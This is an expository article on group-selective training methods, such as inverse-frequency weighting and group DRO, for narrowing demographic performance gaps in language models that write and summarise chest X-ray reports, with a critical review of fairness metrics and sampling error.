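# Group-selective optimisation for reducing bias in language-model training

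## How average-loss training can leave some groups worse served

Group-selective optimisation trains a machine-learning model so that its errors fall less heavily on particular groups of people. Developers usually train a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, to minimise its average error. That average can be low even when results are much worse for some patients, customers or speakers. Group-selective methods give more weight to groups with poor results, or train only on the cases with the largest errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, built such a method for medical text and tested it on models that write and summarise chest X-ray reports. In their work, a group is a set of examples that share a demographic attribute, such as sex, race or age band, or a combination of these.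 The gap is the difference between the best and worst groups' scores on one measure.

In research on language models, "bias" can mean that a system works less well for one group, which is the kind of gap discussed here, or that its text attaches a negative generalisation to a group. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) calls the first "disparate system performance" and separates it from the second, stereotyping. It illustrates disparate performance with software that fails to recognise African-American English as English, and stereotyping with text that links Muslims with terrorism. Other papers merge the two. *Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines bias as any systematic error, stereotype or prejudice that disadvantages a group.

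Unequal quality of service and stereotyping have to be detected and repaired differently. Chen and colleagues describe two similar patients, a woman and a man, who both have an enlarged heart. The generated summary for the woman mentions it, but the man's leaves it out. Nothing in the man's summary is offensive, and a reader would need the original findings to notice the omission. To establish a pattern, a researcher has to compare scores over many patients. Group-selective training aims to reduce this unequal quality of service, but it does not directly address stereotypes. If the training texts contain stereotypes, a model that imitates those texts more closely will reproduce them more faithfully.

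### What the average counts

A language model takes text, and in radiology sometimes an image, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of text, where it learns grammar and facts solely by predicting the next token (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task. Each example pairs an input with a reference text, which is the output the developers want. For an X-ray model, the reference is the radiologist's report.

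The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. At each position in the reference, the model receives the input and the reference tokens so far, and gives some probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is $-\ln p$. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The loss of a whole example, with input $x$ and reference tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, is the mean over positions:

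$$\ell(x, y) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training then lowers the loss by making small adjustments to the model's parameters $\theta$, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. For each batch of examples, the program computes the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. In average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), $L$ is the unweighted mean of the losses of all the examples.

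Suppose a training set holds 80 examples from group A, with an average loss of 1.0, and 20 from group B, with an average loss of 1.6. In terms of probabilities, the model typically gives the right token about 0.37 for group A and about 0.20 for group B. The overall loss is

$$L = 0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 1.6 = 1.12$$

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the training data and has a loss of 1.0, while group B makes up 20% and has a loss of 1.6. Lowering A's loss by 0.1 cuts the average by 0.08, but the same improvement for B cuts it by only 0.02, although B starts from a worse position. An update that lowered A's loss by 0.1 and raised B's by 0.3 would still reduce the average, from 1.12 to 1.10, while widening the gap between the groups from 0.6 to 1.0.

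This arithmetic makes harm to the smaller group possible but far from certain. The groups share a language and a human anatomy, so most updates probably help both. Conflict arises when the model has too little capacity or training time to fit both groups well, or when the same input calls for different outputs in each. Cross-entropy also partly corrects the imbalance. Its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the right token is $p - 1$, which is larger in magnitude for badly predicted tokens, so group B's examples will often contribute more than a fifth of the total gradient. Still, the same improvement in a group's loss changes the average only in proportion to the group's size. Gallegos and colleagues list weighting all training examples equally, and optimising accuracy over a measure of fairness, among the ways in which training can add to the bias already in the data. They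 also note that aggregate scores hide the result. A developer who watched only the overall loss of 1.10 would be satisfied and miss any harm to group B.

### Chest X-ray reports and how researchers score them

Most research on automatic X-ray reporting relies on a few public collections. The largest is MIMIC-CXR, according to *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024). Johnson, Pollard and colleagues assembled it from the records of a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, 2019). It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients between 2011 and 2016, with reports that radiologists wrote during routine care. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for instance in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*.

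A report usually has a findings section, which describes what the image shows, and an impression, which briefly summarises what matters most. In report generation, the model receives the images and writes the text; in report summarisation, it receives the findings and writes the impression. The version that Chen and colleagues prepared has 102,238 training cases, split almost evenly between men (50,273) and women (51,965). There are 64,783 White patients and 19,568 Black patients, a ratio close to the 80 to 20 in the example above.

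Researchers can score each generated text with ROUGE, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* for scoring summaries. It counts the words that the text shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 is the fraction of the reference's single words that appear in the generated text, and ROUGE-2 is the same fraction for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin shows a limit of ROUGE-2 with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each match one of its three word pairs, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score even though the second reverses who killed whom. Their ROUGE-L scores differ, at 0.75 and 0.5.

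Word overlap is often misleading in radiology because so much of a report consists of short denials. If the reference is "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), the text "small pleural effusion" matches two of its three words but is clinically wrong, while "effusion is absent" matches one word and is right. ROUGE measures surface accuracy, or how closely the wording matches, so researchers add a second score for domain correctness, or whether the text states the right facts for its field.

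For chest X-rays, that second score commonly comes from the CheXpert labeller. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced this rule-based program, which turns free-text reports into checklists. Each checklist has 14 entries, made up of 12 abnormalities such as pneumonia, fracture and an enlarged heart, plus "Support Devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "No Finding". The program first searches the report for phrases that radiologists have collected for each entry. It then uses rules about the surrounding words to classify every mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It checks for some kinds of uncertainty before it checks for negation, so that "cannot exclude pneumothorax" does not count as a denial. Finally, it combines the mentions of each entry. One positive mention makes the entry positive, an uncertain mention counts only if there is no positive one, and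 an entry that the report never mentions stays blank. To score a generated report, researchers run the labeller on both it and the reference report, then compare the two checklists. Precision is the share of findings in the generated report that are also in the reference, recall is the share of findings in the reference that are also in the generated report, and F1 combines the two.

The labeller makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some findings than on others. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, compared its output with a radiologist's reading of 687 reports. Its F1 for detecting any mention of a finding was 0.97 for pleural effusion and 0.46 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central shadow of the chest. Its F1 for recognising uncertainty about pneumonia in a report was 0.47.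 Chen and colleagues defend the score by saying that it outperformed radiologists, but that result belongs to a separate image classifier in the CheXpert paper and is not evidence about the program that reads text.

### Where a gap comes from, and what reweighting can reach

Unequal weight in the average is one of several possible sources of a gap between groups, and reweighting will not fix the others. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error from systematically missing the pattern in a group's data. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one limited sample when another would have given a different model. The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences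 in these three parts. The theorem covers classification and numerical prediction, so for generated text it is a helpful analogy. Reweighting acts most directly on bias, because the weights determine how a single model compromises between groups.

A shortage of examples is mainly a problem of variance. Extra weight makes a small group's existing examples more influential but adds no new patients, and a model that sees the same 20 cases with more weight may memorise them. The proper remedy is more data. In the medical experiments, Chen, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between the number of cases in a group and its ROUGE score, so size matters somewhat. It is clearly not the only factor, since Black patients, the smaller group, had higher ROUGE scores than White patients. The researchers also added male cases until men were as numerous as women, and the gap between them persisted.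 This was a weak test of whether group size explains the gap, because the men's group had been only about 1,700 cases short, or about three per cent of its size.

Inputs from some groups are also harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues note that some patients in MIMIC-CXR were too ill to stand or sit upright, and that poor positioning, cropping and obstructing objects are common in the images. If frail patients are concentrated in one age group, that group will have worse images. Weighting can help when the images contain the evidence but the model has learned too little about such images. Error caused by missing evidence is noise. The 2018 analysis proves that when noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information or more error than the achievable minimum.

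The length of the reference report affects the score more than the patient does. A longer report contains more for the model to reproduce, and Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.21 between reference length and ROUGE, which accounts for less than five per cent of the variation in scores. Reports on older patients averaged 62.89 words, against 60.23 for younger patients. Reweighting might improve the model's long reports, but the reference reports would still be longer on average for older patients.

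Disease rates also complicate the comparison. Cases with more positive findings generally had higher CheXpert scores (a correlation of 0.26), apparently because the models tend to mention disease. A group's score therefore depends partly on how ill its members are. If a model caught 90 per cent of effusions and 60 per cent of pneumonias in every group, a group with more pneumonia would score lower even though the model treated each disease identically across groups. Giving that group extra weight could still help by exposing the model to more pneumonia, but the benefit would reach all patients with the disease.

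Reweighting can do damage when labels are poor. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that concludes there is nothing to suggest pneumonia, but that the CheXpert labeller marked positive for it. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert disagreed with a substantial number. A model that writes reports is trained on the radiologist's text, so labelling errors mostly distort its scoring. They also affect training when a method uses CheXpert scores to help pick its cases, as Chen, Wang and colleagues' method does. If the reference reports for a group are themselves careless or wrong, they will raise that group's loss, and extra weight will train the model harder on the mistakes.

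Group weighting uses the demographic labels to multiply each group's loss by a weight, so that group B's 20 examples could count for as much as group A's 80. Hard-case selection ignores the labels and trains on whichever cases currently have the highest loss. The expectation is that badly served groups will have more than their share of these cases.

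## What makes a group underperforming

A group-selective method has to identify underperforming groups, meaning those whose expected result on a stated measure falls short of a stated reference level. The measure might be cross-entropy, ROUGE or the CheXpert score. The reference level might be the best group's result or the best result any model could achieve for that group. The same model can have a different worst group under each definition, even on the same patients.

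### Raw loss, excess loss and task score

The simplest measure is raw loss, the average cross-entropy over a group's examples. It gives no indication of how low that loss could go. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, therefore use excess loss. For a model $f$ and a group $g$,

$$R_g(f) = L_g(f) - L_g^{*}$$

where $L_g(f)$ is the raw loss and $L_g^{*}$ is the lowest loss that a model of the chosen type could reach on that group. An excess loss of zero means that no model of that type could do better for the group. A task score, such as CheXpert F1, measures the finished text instead of the probabilities behind it.

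Here are invented figures for three groups of X-ray patients:

| Group | Raw loss | Lowest achievable loss | Excess loss | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

Group A has the worst raw loss, group B the worst excess loss and group C the worst task score. Group A might consist of frail patients with blurred images and long reports, for whom the model already does almost as well as it can. Group B's images contain evidence that the model has not learned to use. Group C's patients are mostly healthy, so the model easily predicts the standard phrases in their reports but misses the few findings they have. Extra weight on group A could lower its loss by at most 0.1, while the same extra weight on group B could lower its loss by five times as much. Weighting groups by either loss would not prioritise group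 C.

Relying on raw loss is most clearly dangerous when a group's labels are noisy. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes that one noisy group can dominate a worst-group objective, so that training largely ignores the others. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates this with two groups of 450 examples and a third group of 100, with a fifth of the training labels flipped in one of the large groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group, trained only on the noisy group because its loss always stayed highest, and gave the small group no weight. If there were two classes, the flipped labels alone would keep the noisy group's cross-entropy above about 0.50 for any model that could not memorise them.

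Excess loss avoids this problem, but calculating it requires an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. Konti and colleagues estimate this with a separate model for each group. They split the group's patients into several parts, choose and train a model using all but one part, and record its loss on the part left out. They repeat this for every part and average the results. They then subtract a margin for sampling uncertainty, which is larger for smaller groups, because overestimating the minimum would hide some of the group's excess loss.

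This works for the small models in the medical experiments, but a language model would need several fine-tuning runs per group. Small groups would also be a problem, because a model trained on only a few patients may perform poorly, and its loss would then be a bad guide to the loss achievable for that group. The margin allows for noise in the average but doesn't account for a shortage of training data.

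A low excess loss also does not show that patients are getting good care. Konti and colleagues prove that, within one population, the achievable loss for patients who receive additional tests is no higher than for patients who do not, because a model need not use the extra results. A group that gets fewer tests may therefore have zero excess loss and still get inaccurate predictions, which more tests might improve but more training would not.

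### Gaps that remain under an ideal model

Groups often score unequally even when a model is as good as it could be. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, considered an ideal model that always gives the true probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and several ways in which groups might differ, such as in their disease rates or in how a disease presents. In every case, the model's average performance could still differ between groups. A gap in scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but on its own it is weak evidence that a model serves a group poorly.

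One proposal is to add a controlled comparison. An evaluator chooses a variable, such as disease, reweights the whole population to have the same mix of diseases as the group, and compares the reweighted score with the group's actual score. If a disease looks the same in everyone and only its frequency differs, the two scores should match, provided that the model does not use group membership as an input. Any remaining difference needs an explanation other than disease frequency.

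Controlling for a variable can also hide a fixable fault. Suppose a model reads portable X-rays badly, and older patients have more of them. Controlling for image type would make the age gap disappear, although better training on portable images might have helped older patients most. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot always distinguish a poorly fitted model from an ideal one.

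*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write X-ray reports and shows how much controls matter in practice. One of its measures, RadGraph-F1, extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them from two reports and scores the overlap. For an existing model, LLaVA-Rad, the gap between age groups was 19.97 points, but it fell to 10.38 when the paper compared age groups only among patients of the same race and sex. The race gap fell from 6.20 to 3.59, and the gap between men and women from 2.23 to 1.17. Roughly half of each gap thus seems to come from differences in the groups' other characteristics.

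### The baseline audit

Before changing any training, Chen and colleagues audited ordinary models on three tasks. R2Gen, a specialised model, wrote reports from X-ray images, and the language model BART-large summarised written findings. A smaller version of BART and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarised medical papers. The X-ray test set held 1,341 cases.

On both X-ray tasks, female, young and Black patients had higher ROUGE scores than male, older and White patients. On CheXpert, female, older and White patients did better in 15 of 18 settings (two tasks, three attributes and three scores: precision, recall and F1). Men therefore usually did worse on both measures, but the order reversed for age and race. A method that used ROUGE to choose groups would give extra weight to older and White patients, while one that used CheXpert would usually favour younger and Black patients.

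The result in 15 of 18 settings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 18 settings are closer to six separate comparisons. F1 is calculated from precision and recall, and all three scores come from the same generated reports. The paper-summarising task provides little evidence about patients, because its "groups" are the populations that the papers study. Papers about older people generally got better summaries, but this may be because of how those papers are written.

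Results differ further in audits of other models on images from the same Boston hospital. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier that detects abnormalities, using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a healthy one. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often CheXzero, a model that learned from images and their reports without disease labels, wrongly classified ill patients as having "no finding".

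| Audit and measure | Worse-served sex | Worse-served age group | Worse-served racial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ROUGE | Men | 65 and over | White |
| Chen and colleagues, CheXpert (most settings) | Men | Under 65 | Black |
| Lin and colleagues, AUC | Men | 60 and over | Black |
| Yang and colleagues, ill patients classified as healthy | Women | 18 to 40 | Black |

The rows also differ in model, age band and racial categories, so they do not isolate the effect of the measures. But Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal within a single model. Groups with a high rate of missed illness tended to have a low rate of false alarms, and vice versa. A model would produce this pattern if it classified some groups as healthy more readily than others. Which group is worse served then depends on a clinical judgement about whether a missed illness or a false alarm does more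 harm.

### Small groups and badly served groups

A group's size in the training data does not reliably predict how well a model serves it. In the experiments of Bhosale and colleagues, White patients were the largest racial group in the training data but did not have the best scores under any of the models. Black patients almost always had the best scores, with less than half as many examples. The pattern held for word overlap and for GREEN, a score that uses a language model to identify clinically significant errors. In a Spanish collection, patients over 65 were the largest age group and also never had the best scores.

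Small groups do sometimes have poor results. In a COVID-19 dataset, Lin and colleagues found the lowest AUC for patients who were neither White nor Black, the smallest racial group, although their infection rate (41 per cent) was close to that of White patients (37 per cent). A shortage of data could explain this, but differences in the images could too.

The correlations in the medical text experiments should be interpreted cautiously for a similar reason. Those for reference length and positive findings have p-values so small that they must come from well over a thousand cases, probably the individual test patients. The correlation between group size and ROUGE has a p-value of 0.02, which implies only about 80 data points. That is far more than the six single-attribute groups in the X-ray data, so the calculation presumably includes some groups several times, under different tasks, scores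 or combinations. Repeated points are not independent, so the p-value understates the uncertainty.

The evidence on age also contains an error. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower ROUGE scores of older patients partly to their smaller number of training cases, "45% compared to 54%". The preprint's table gives the same percentages but lists 46,336 younger and 55,902 older patients, which would make the older group 55 per cent of the 102,238 cases. The rows must be swapped in either the percentage column or the count column.

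Other counts from the hospital suggest that the percentages are right. Yang and colleagues report that 55 per cent of its images come from patients aged 60 or over. The share aged 65 or over must be smaller, about 45 per cent if ages were spread evenly between 60 and 80. The match is only suggestive, because Yang and colleagues counted images, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled one image and report from each patient who had several. If the printed counts were correct instead, older patients would have more training data and still score lower on ROUGE, so group size would not explain the difference between age groups.

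### Intersectional groups

Patients belong to several groups at once, and a model may perform worse for a combination, such as Black men, than for either group alone. Chen and colleagues found significant differences in 16 of 18 comparisons between such intersectional groups, but a high count is expected because they chose to highlight the combinations with the largest disparities. In CheXpert, the gap between Black men and White women was larger than the gap between Black and White patients or between men and women. Yang and colleagues instead found especially high rates of missed illness among Black women.

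Chen and colleagues describe the biases as "compounded", but larger gaps between intersectional groups are partly a matter of arithmetic. The average ROUGE score of all women is a weighted average of the scores of White women, Black women and so on. The best of these subgroups must score at least as high as women overall, and the worst must score at least as low. So when an evaluator splits groups further, the difference between the best and the worst can grow or stay the same, but it cannot shrink. (For F1 and AUC, which are not simple averages over patients, this holds only approximately.)

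Suppose women score 2 points above men, and White patients 3 points above Black patients. If these effects add up, White women will score 5 points above Black men, with no extra disadvantage for the combination. A gap clearly larger than 5 points would be evidence of compounding. Chen and colleagues compare the combined gap with each single gap rather than with their sum, so their comparison cannot distinguish compounding from addition.

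### Measures of the gap

Researchers also disagree about how to summarise differences between groups. A systematic review, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, found that studies vary greatly in how they apply group fairness metrics. The most direct summary, the best group's score minus the worst group's, is easy to understand but ignores every group in between.

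*FairGRPO*, a reinforcement-learning method for clinical diagnosis, aims to reduce the standard deviation across groups. This measure takes every group into account, but it doesn't distinguish one group doing badly from one group doing well. Scores of 50, 50, 50 and 40 have a standard deviation of 4.3, and so do scores of 50, 40, 40 and 40. Both summaries can also improve because the better groups get worse.

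To guard against that, Bhosale and colleagues report an equity-scaled score, which divides overall performance $M$ by one plus the gap $\Delta M$ between the best and worst groups:

$$\text{ES-}M = \frac{M}{1 + \Delta M}$$

The equity-scaled score divides a model's overall score by 1 plus the gap between groups, so the choice of units can change which model ranks higher. On RadGraph-F1, LLaVA-Rad scored 29.80 overall with a race gap of 6.20. FairLLaVA, a fine-tuning method that removes demographic information from the model's internal representations, scored 28.52 with a gap of 3.50. With percentages, as in the FairLLaVA paper, the equity-scaled scores are 4.14 for LLaVA-Rad and 6.34 for FairLLaVA, which puts FairLLaVA well ahead. With the same results written as fractions of one, the scores are 0.281 and 0.276, and LLaVA-Rad is slightly ahead.

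On the percentage scale, the gap lowers the equity-scaled score so much that a poor model can rank above a much better one. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had an overall GREEN score of 16.10 and a race gap of 1.88, while FairLLaVA had 34.32 and 9.97. Qwen's equity-scaled score is higher (5.59 against 3.11), but FairLLaVA was better for every racial group, because its worst group cannot have scored below 24.35 and Qwen's best cannot have scored above 17.98. Bhosale and colleagues recognise that some general models benefit from this artefact. Anyone comparing methods should look at each group's score as well as the summary score.

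### What the Metric-aware Fairness Difference measures

Chen and colleagues report their main fairness results, including a large reduction after training, as changes in the Metric-aware Fairness Difference (MFD). They base it on the pairwise fairness difference that Lin and colleagues used for classifiers, which takes the highest group's value and subtracts the lowest. Their prose describes MFD in the same way, for any chosen score. Their formula is different:

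$$\text{MFD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_1(i) - m_2(i)|$$

Here $n$ is "the number of instances", and $m_1(i)$ and $m_2(i)$ are the scores of the $i$-th instance in each of two groups. If an instance is a patient, the formula compares the first woman with the first man, the second woman with the second man, and so on. There is no reason to pair these patients, and the groups may differ in size.

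Averaging absolute differences between unpaired patients gives a large number when there is no gap at all. Suppose the scores in both groups follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two random patients then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

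$$\text{MFD} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

A gap of $0.2\,\sigma$ between group means would raise this version of MFD only from about $1.13\,\sigma$ to $1.14\,\sigma$. A method could reduce it substantially by making all patients' scores more alike, without narrowing that gap.

Something similar may have happened when Bhosale and colleagues paired women and men with the same CheXpert findings and similar images. For LLaVA-Rad, the RadGraph-F1 gap across these pairs was 17.93 points, although the averages for women and men differed by only 2.23. If the 17.93 is an average of absolute differences, most of it is probably ordinary variation between patients.

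The index $i$ in MFD more likely runs over repeated training runs. Chen and colleagues repeated every experiment at least five times, and it would make sense to calculate the difference between group averages in each run and then take the mean. With two groups, this agrees with the prose definition and gives a value near zero when the groups are truly equal. However, their figure of MFD results defines a mark for p-values below 0.001, from a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rank order of two sets of values. With five runs on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 252, or about 0.004. Either there were more runs, or the test used some other unit, or the mark appears only in the caption. The best-minus-worst reading is still the most plausible, but the published formula does not confirm it.

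### Sampling error and the worst of many groups

Even a well-defined gap is hard to measure in small groups. A test set of 1,341 cases with the same mix as the training data would include roughly 425 White women and 128 Black men. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard errors of the two groups' averages would be 0.7 and 1.3 points. The averages would have to differ by about 3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Bhosale and colleagues had only 51 Hispanic and 77 Asian patients in their test set, and they report large variance in both the gaps and the equity-scaled scores.

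Chance also pushes the estimated gap upwards. Some groups will look better than they are and others worse, and an evaluator who takes the maximum and the minimum picks out exactly these errors. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed by proof or simulation that six common summaries of group differences all overstate the true disparity, including best minus worst. For the variance across $K$ groups, the expected excess has a simple form:

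$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s score. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80 per cent. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The best and worst groups would typically differ by about 28 points, although the model treats everyone equally.

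The overstatement grows quickly with the number of groups. If the model performs equally well on all groups, the groups are equal in size and errors are normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and worst measured results is 1.13 standard errors for two groups, 2.33 for five and 4.32 for forty. Splitting a fixed test set into forty groups instead of five also makes each standard error 2.8 times as large. Together, these effects make the spurious gap about five times as wide. An evaluator could easily mistake this noise for evidence that a model is less fair across combinations of age and race than across race alone.

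Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error. The confidence intervals need a further correction because the usual bootstrap resamples the observed data, which adds a second layer of sampling error. In 1,000 simulations where the groups truly performed equally, the ordinary 95 per cent intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99 per cent of the time. On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences between racial and age groups in how often a model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero. Bhosale and colleagues also use a bootstrap, so their intervals for the gap may well be shifted upward too.

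Leaving out small groups avoids the noise, but then nobody learns whether the model works for them. For example, Lin and colleagues did not report racial differences for one eye disease because too few of the images came from Black patients. That may have been the right statistical decision, but collecting more test cases from small groups is better where possible.

Sampling error is far worse during training, when a method may have to estimate each group's performance from a single batch. Chen and colleagues trained BART on batches of eight cases. Black patients made up 19 per cent of the data, so a batch contains one or two of them on average, and about 18 per cent of batches contain none. If a method picked the worst-performing racial group from each batch alone, its choice would mostly reflect chance, so group weighting needs to carry information from one batch to the next.

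## Reweighting groups that are known by label

When every training example carries a group label, a developer can replace the overall mean loss with a weighted sum of group losses:

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss on group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. Average-loss training sets each weight to the group's share of the data. In the running example, group A has 80 examples and a loss of 1.0, and group B has 20 examples and a loss of 1.6, so average-loss training gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Group-weighting methods differ mainly in how they choose other values.

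### Fixed weights and worst-group weights

Inverse-frequency weighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. An example from A gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and one from B gets 1/0.2 = 5, so the two groups count equally overall. Once the weights are normalised, the objective is the mean of the two group losses, 1.3. An update that lowers A's loss by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.3 reduces the unweighted objective but raises the weighted one from 1.3 to 1.4. Drawing each group with equal probability when filling a batch has the same effect on average, without changing the loss function.

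This rule weights a group by how many examples it has, regardless of how well the model performs on it. Men and women are almost equally numerous in the X-ray data of Chen and colleagues, so their weights would be 2.03 and 1.97, and the performance gap between them would hardly change. For race, the rule would count each Black patient's case 3.3 times as much as each White patient's. That might help with the CheXpert score, on which Black patients usually did worse, but on ROUGE it would favour the group that already scored higher.

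A second rule uses only the losses, giving the group with the highest loss a weight of one and every other group zero at each step. In the example, A's 80 cases would get no weight until B's loss fell below A's, and then B's cases would get none. With small batches, which group has the highest loss often depends on chance, so the training signal fluctuates. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) saw instability in an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step, and replaced this choice with gradual changes in weight.

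### The group DRO algorithm

Their method, group DRO, solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of all permitted weights. For any fixed model, the sum is largest when the worst group has all the weight, so the inner maximum is simply the worst group's loss (1.6 in the example). The goal is therefore the same as under the second rule, but the algorithm moves towards the maximum in small steps:

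1. Measure each group's loss $L_g$ with the current model.
2. Multiply each weight by the exponential of a step size times that loss: $q_g' = q_g \exp(\eta_q L_g)$.
3. Divide the new weights by their total, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the parameters against the weighted gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$.

Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. Step 2 multiplies A's weight by $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ and B's by $e^{0.8} = 2.23$, giving 0.82 and 1.11. Normalising gives weights of about 0.43 and 0.57, and the parameters move against $0.43\,\nabla L_A + 0.57\,\nabla L_B$. If the losses stayed the same, B's weight would reach 0.65 after two updates and 0.95 after ten. Usually B's loss falls as its weight rises, which slows the shift, and if B's loss falls below A's, the weight starts to shift back to A.

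Each update multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of its loss, so the weights depend on the sum of losses from all earlier steps. A persistent gap between groups therefore affects the weights much more than one odd batch does. The step size $\eta_q$ controls how strongly each step changes the weights. With $\eta_q = 5$ instead of 0.5, a single step would give B 95 per cent of the weight, and the method would behave much like the worst-group rule.

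The starting weights matter too, at least early on. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a variant of the algorithm that sets each group's starting weight to its share of the data. In the running example, B's weight would then rise only from 0.20 to 0.25 in the first step.

Group DRO adds less than five per cent to training time, according to Sagawa and colleagues. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). After $T$ steps, the expected error of the averaged parameters has an upper bound that is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because their losses are non-convex.

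Convexity also determines whether fixed weights could do the same job. In the convex case, some set of fixed weights always leads to the best worst-group model, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. In the non-convex case there may be no such weights. Suppose only three models are possible, with losses for two groups of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the best worst-group loss, but any weighted average of the two losses is at most 0.5 for one of the other models, so no fixed weights would select the compromise. (This is a simplified version of a counterexample in the 2019 paper.)

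### Memorisation and the need for regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification benchmarks, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words like "never" usually accompany contradictions. Each group in these experiments combines a correct answer with a shortcut feature, so blond men are one group. Such groups are much narrower than a demographic group such as all men, so success on these benchmarks is only indirect evidence about gaps between groups of patients.

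In the first experiments, after ordinary training to convergence, models trained to minimise average loss correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of the worst group's training examples, but only 60.0 per cent of its test examples on Waterbirds, 41.1 per cent on CelebA and 65.7 per cent on MultiNLI. Group DRO reached 76.9, 41.1 and 66.4 per cent respectively. The researchers describe this as no improvement. That description fits CelebA and MultiNLI but not Waterbirds.

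Large networks can memorise their training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so reweighting the losses changes very little. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, had just 56 training pictures, which a network can memorise without learning what they have in common.

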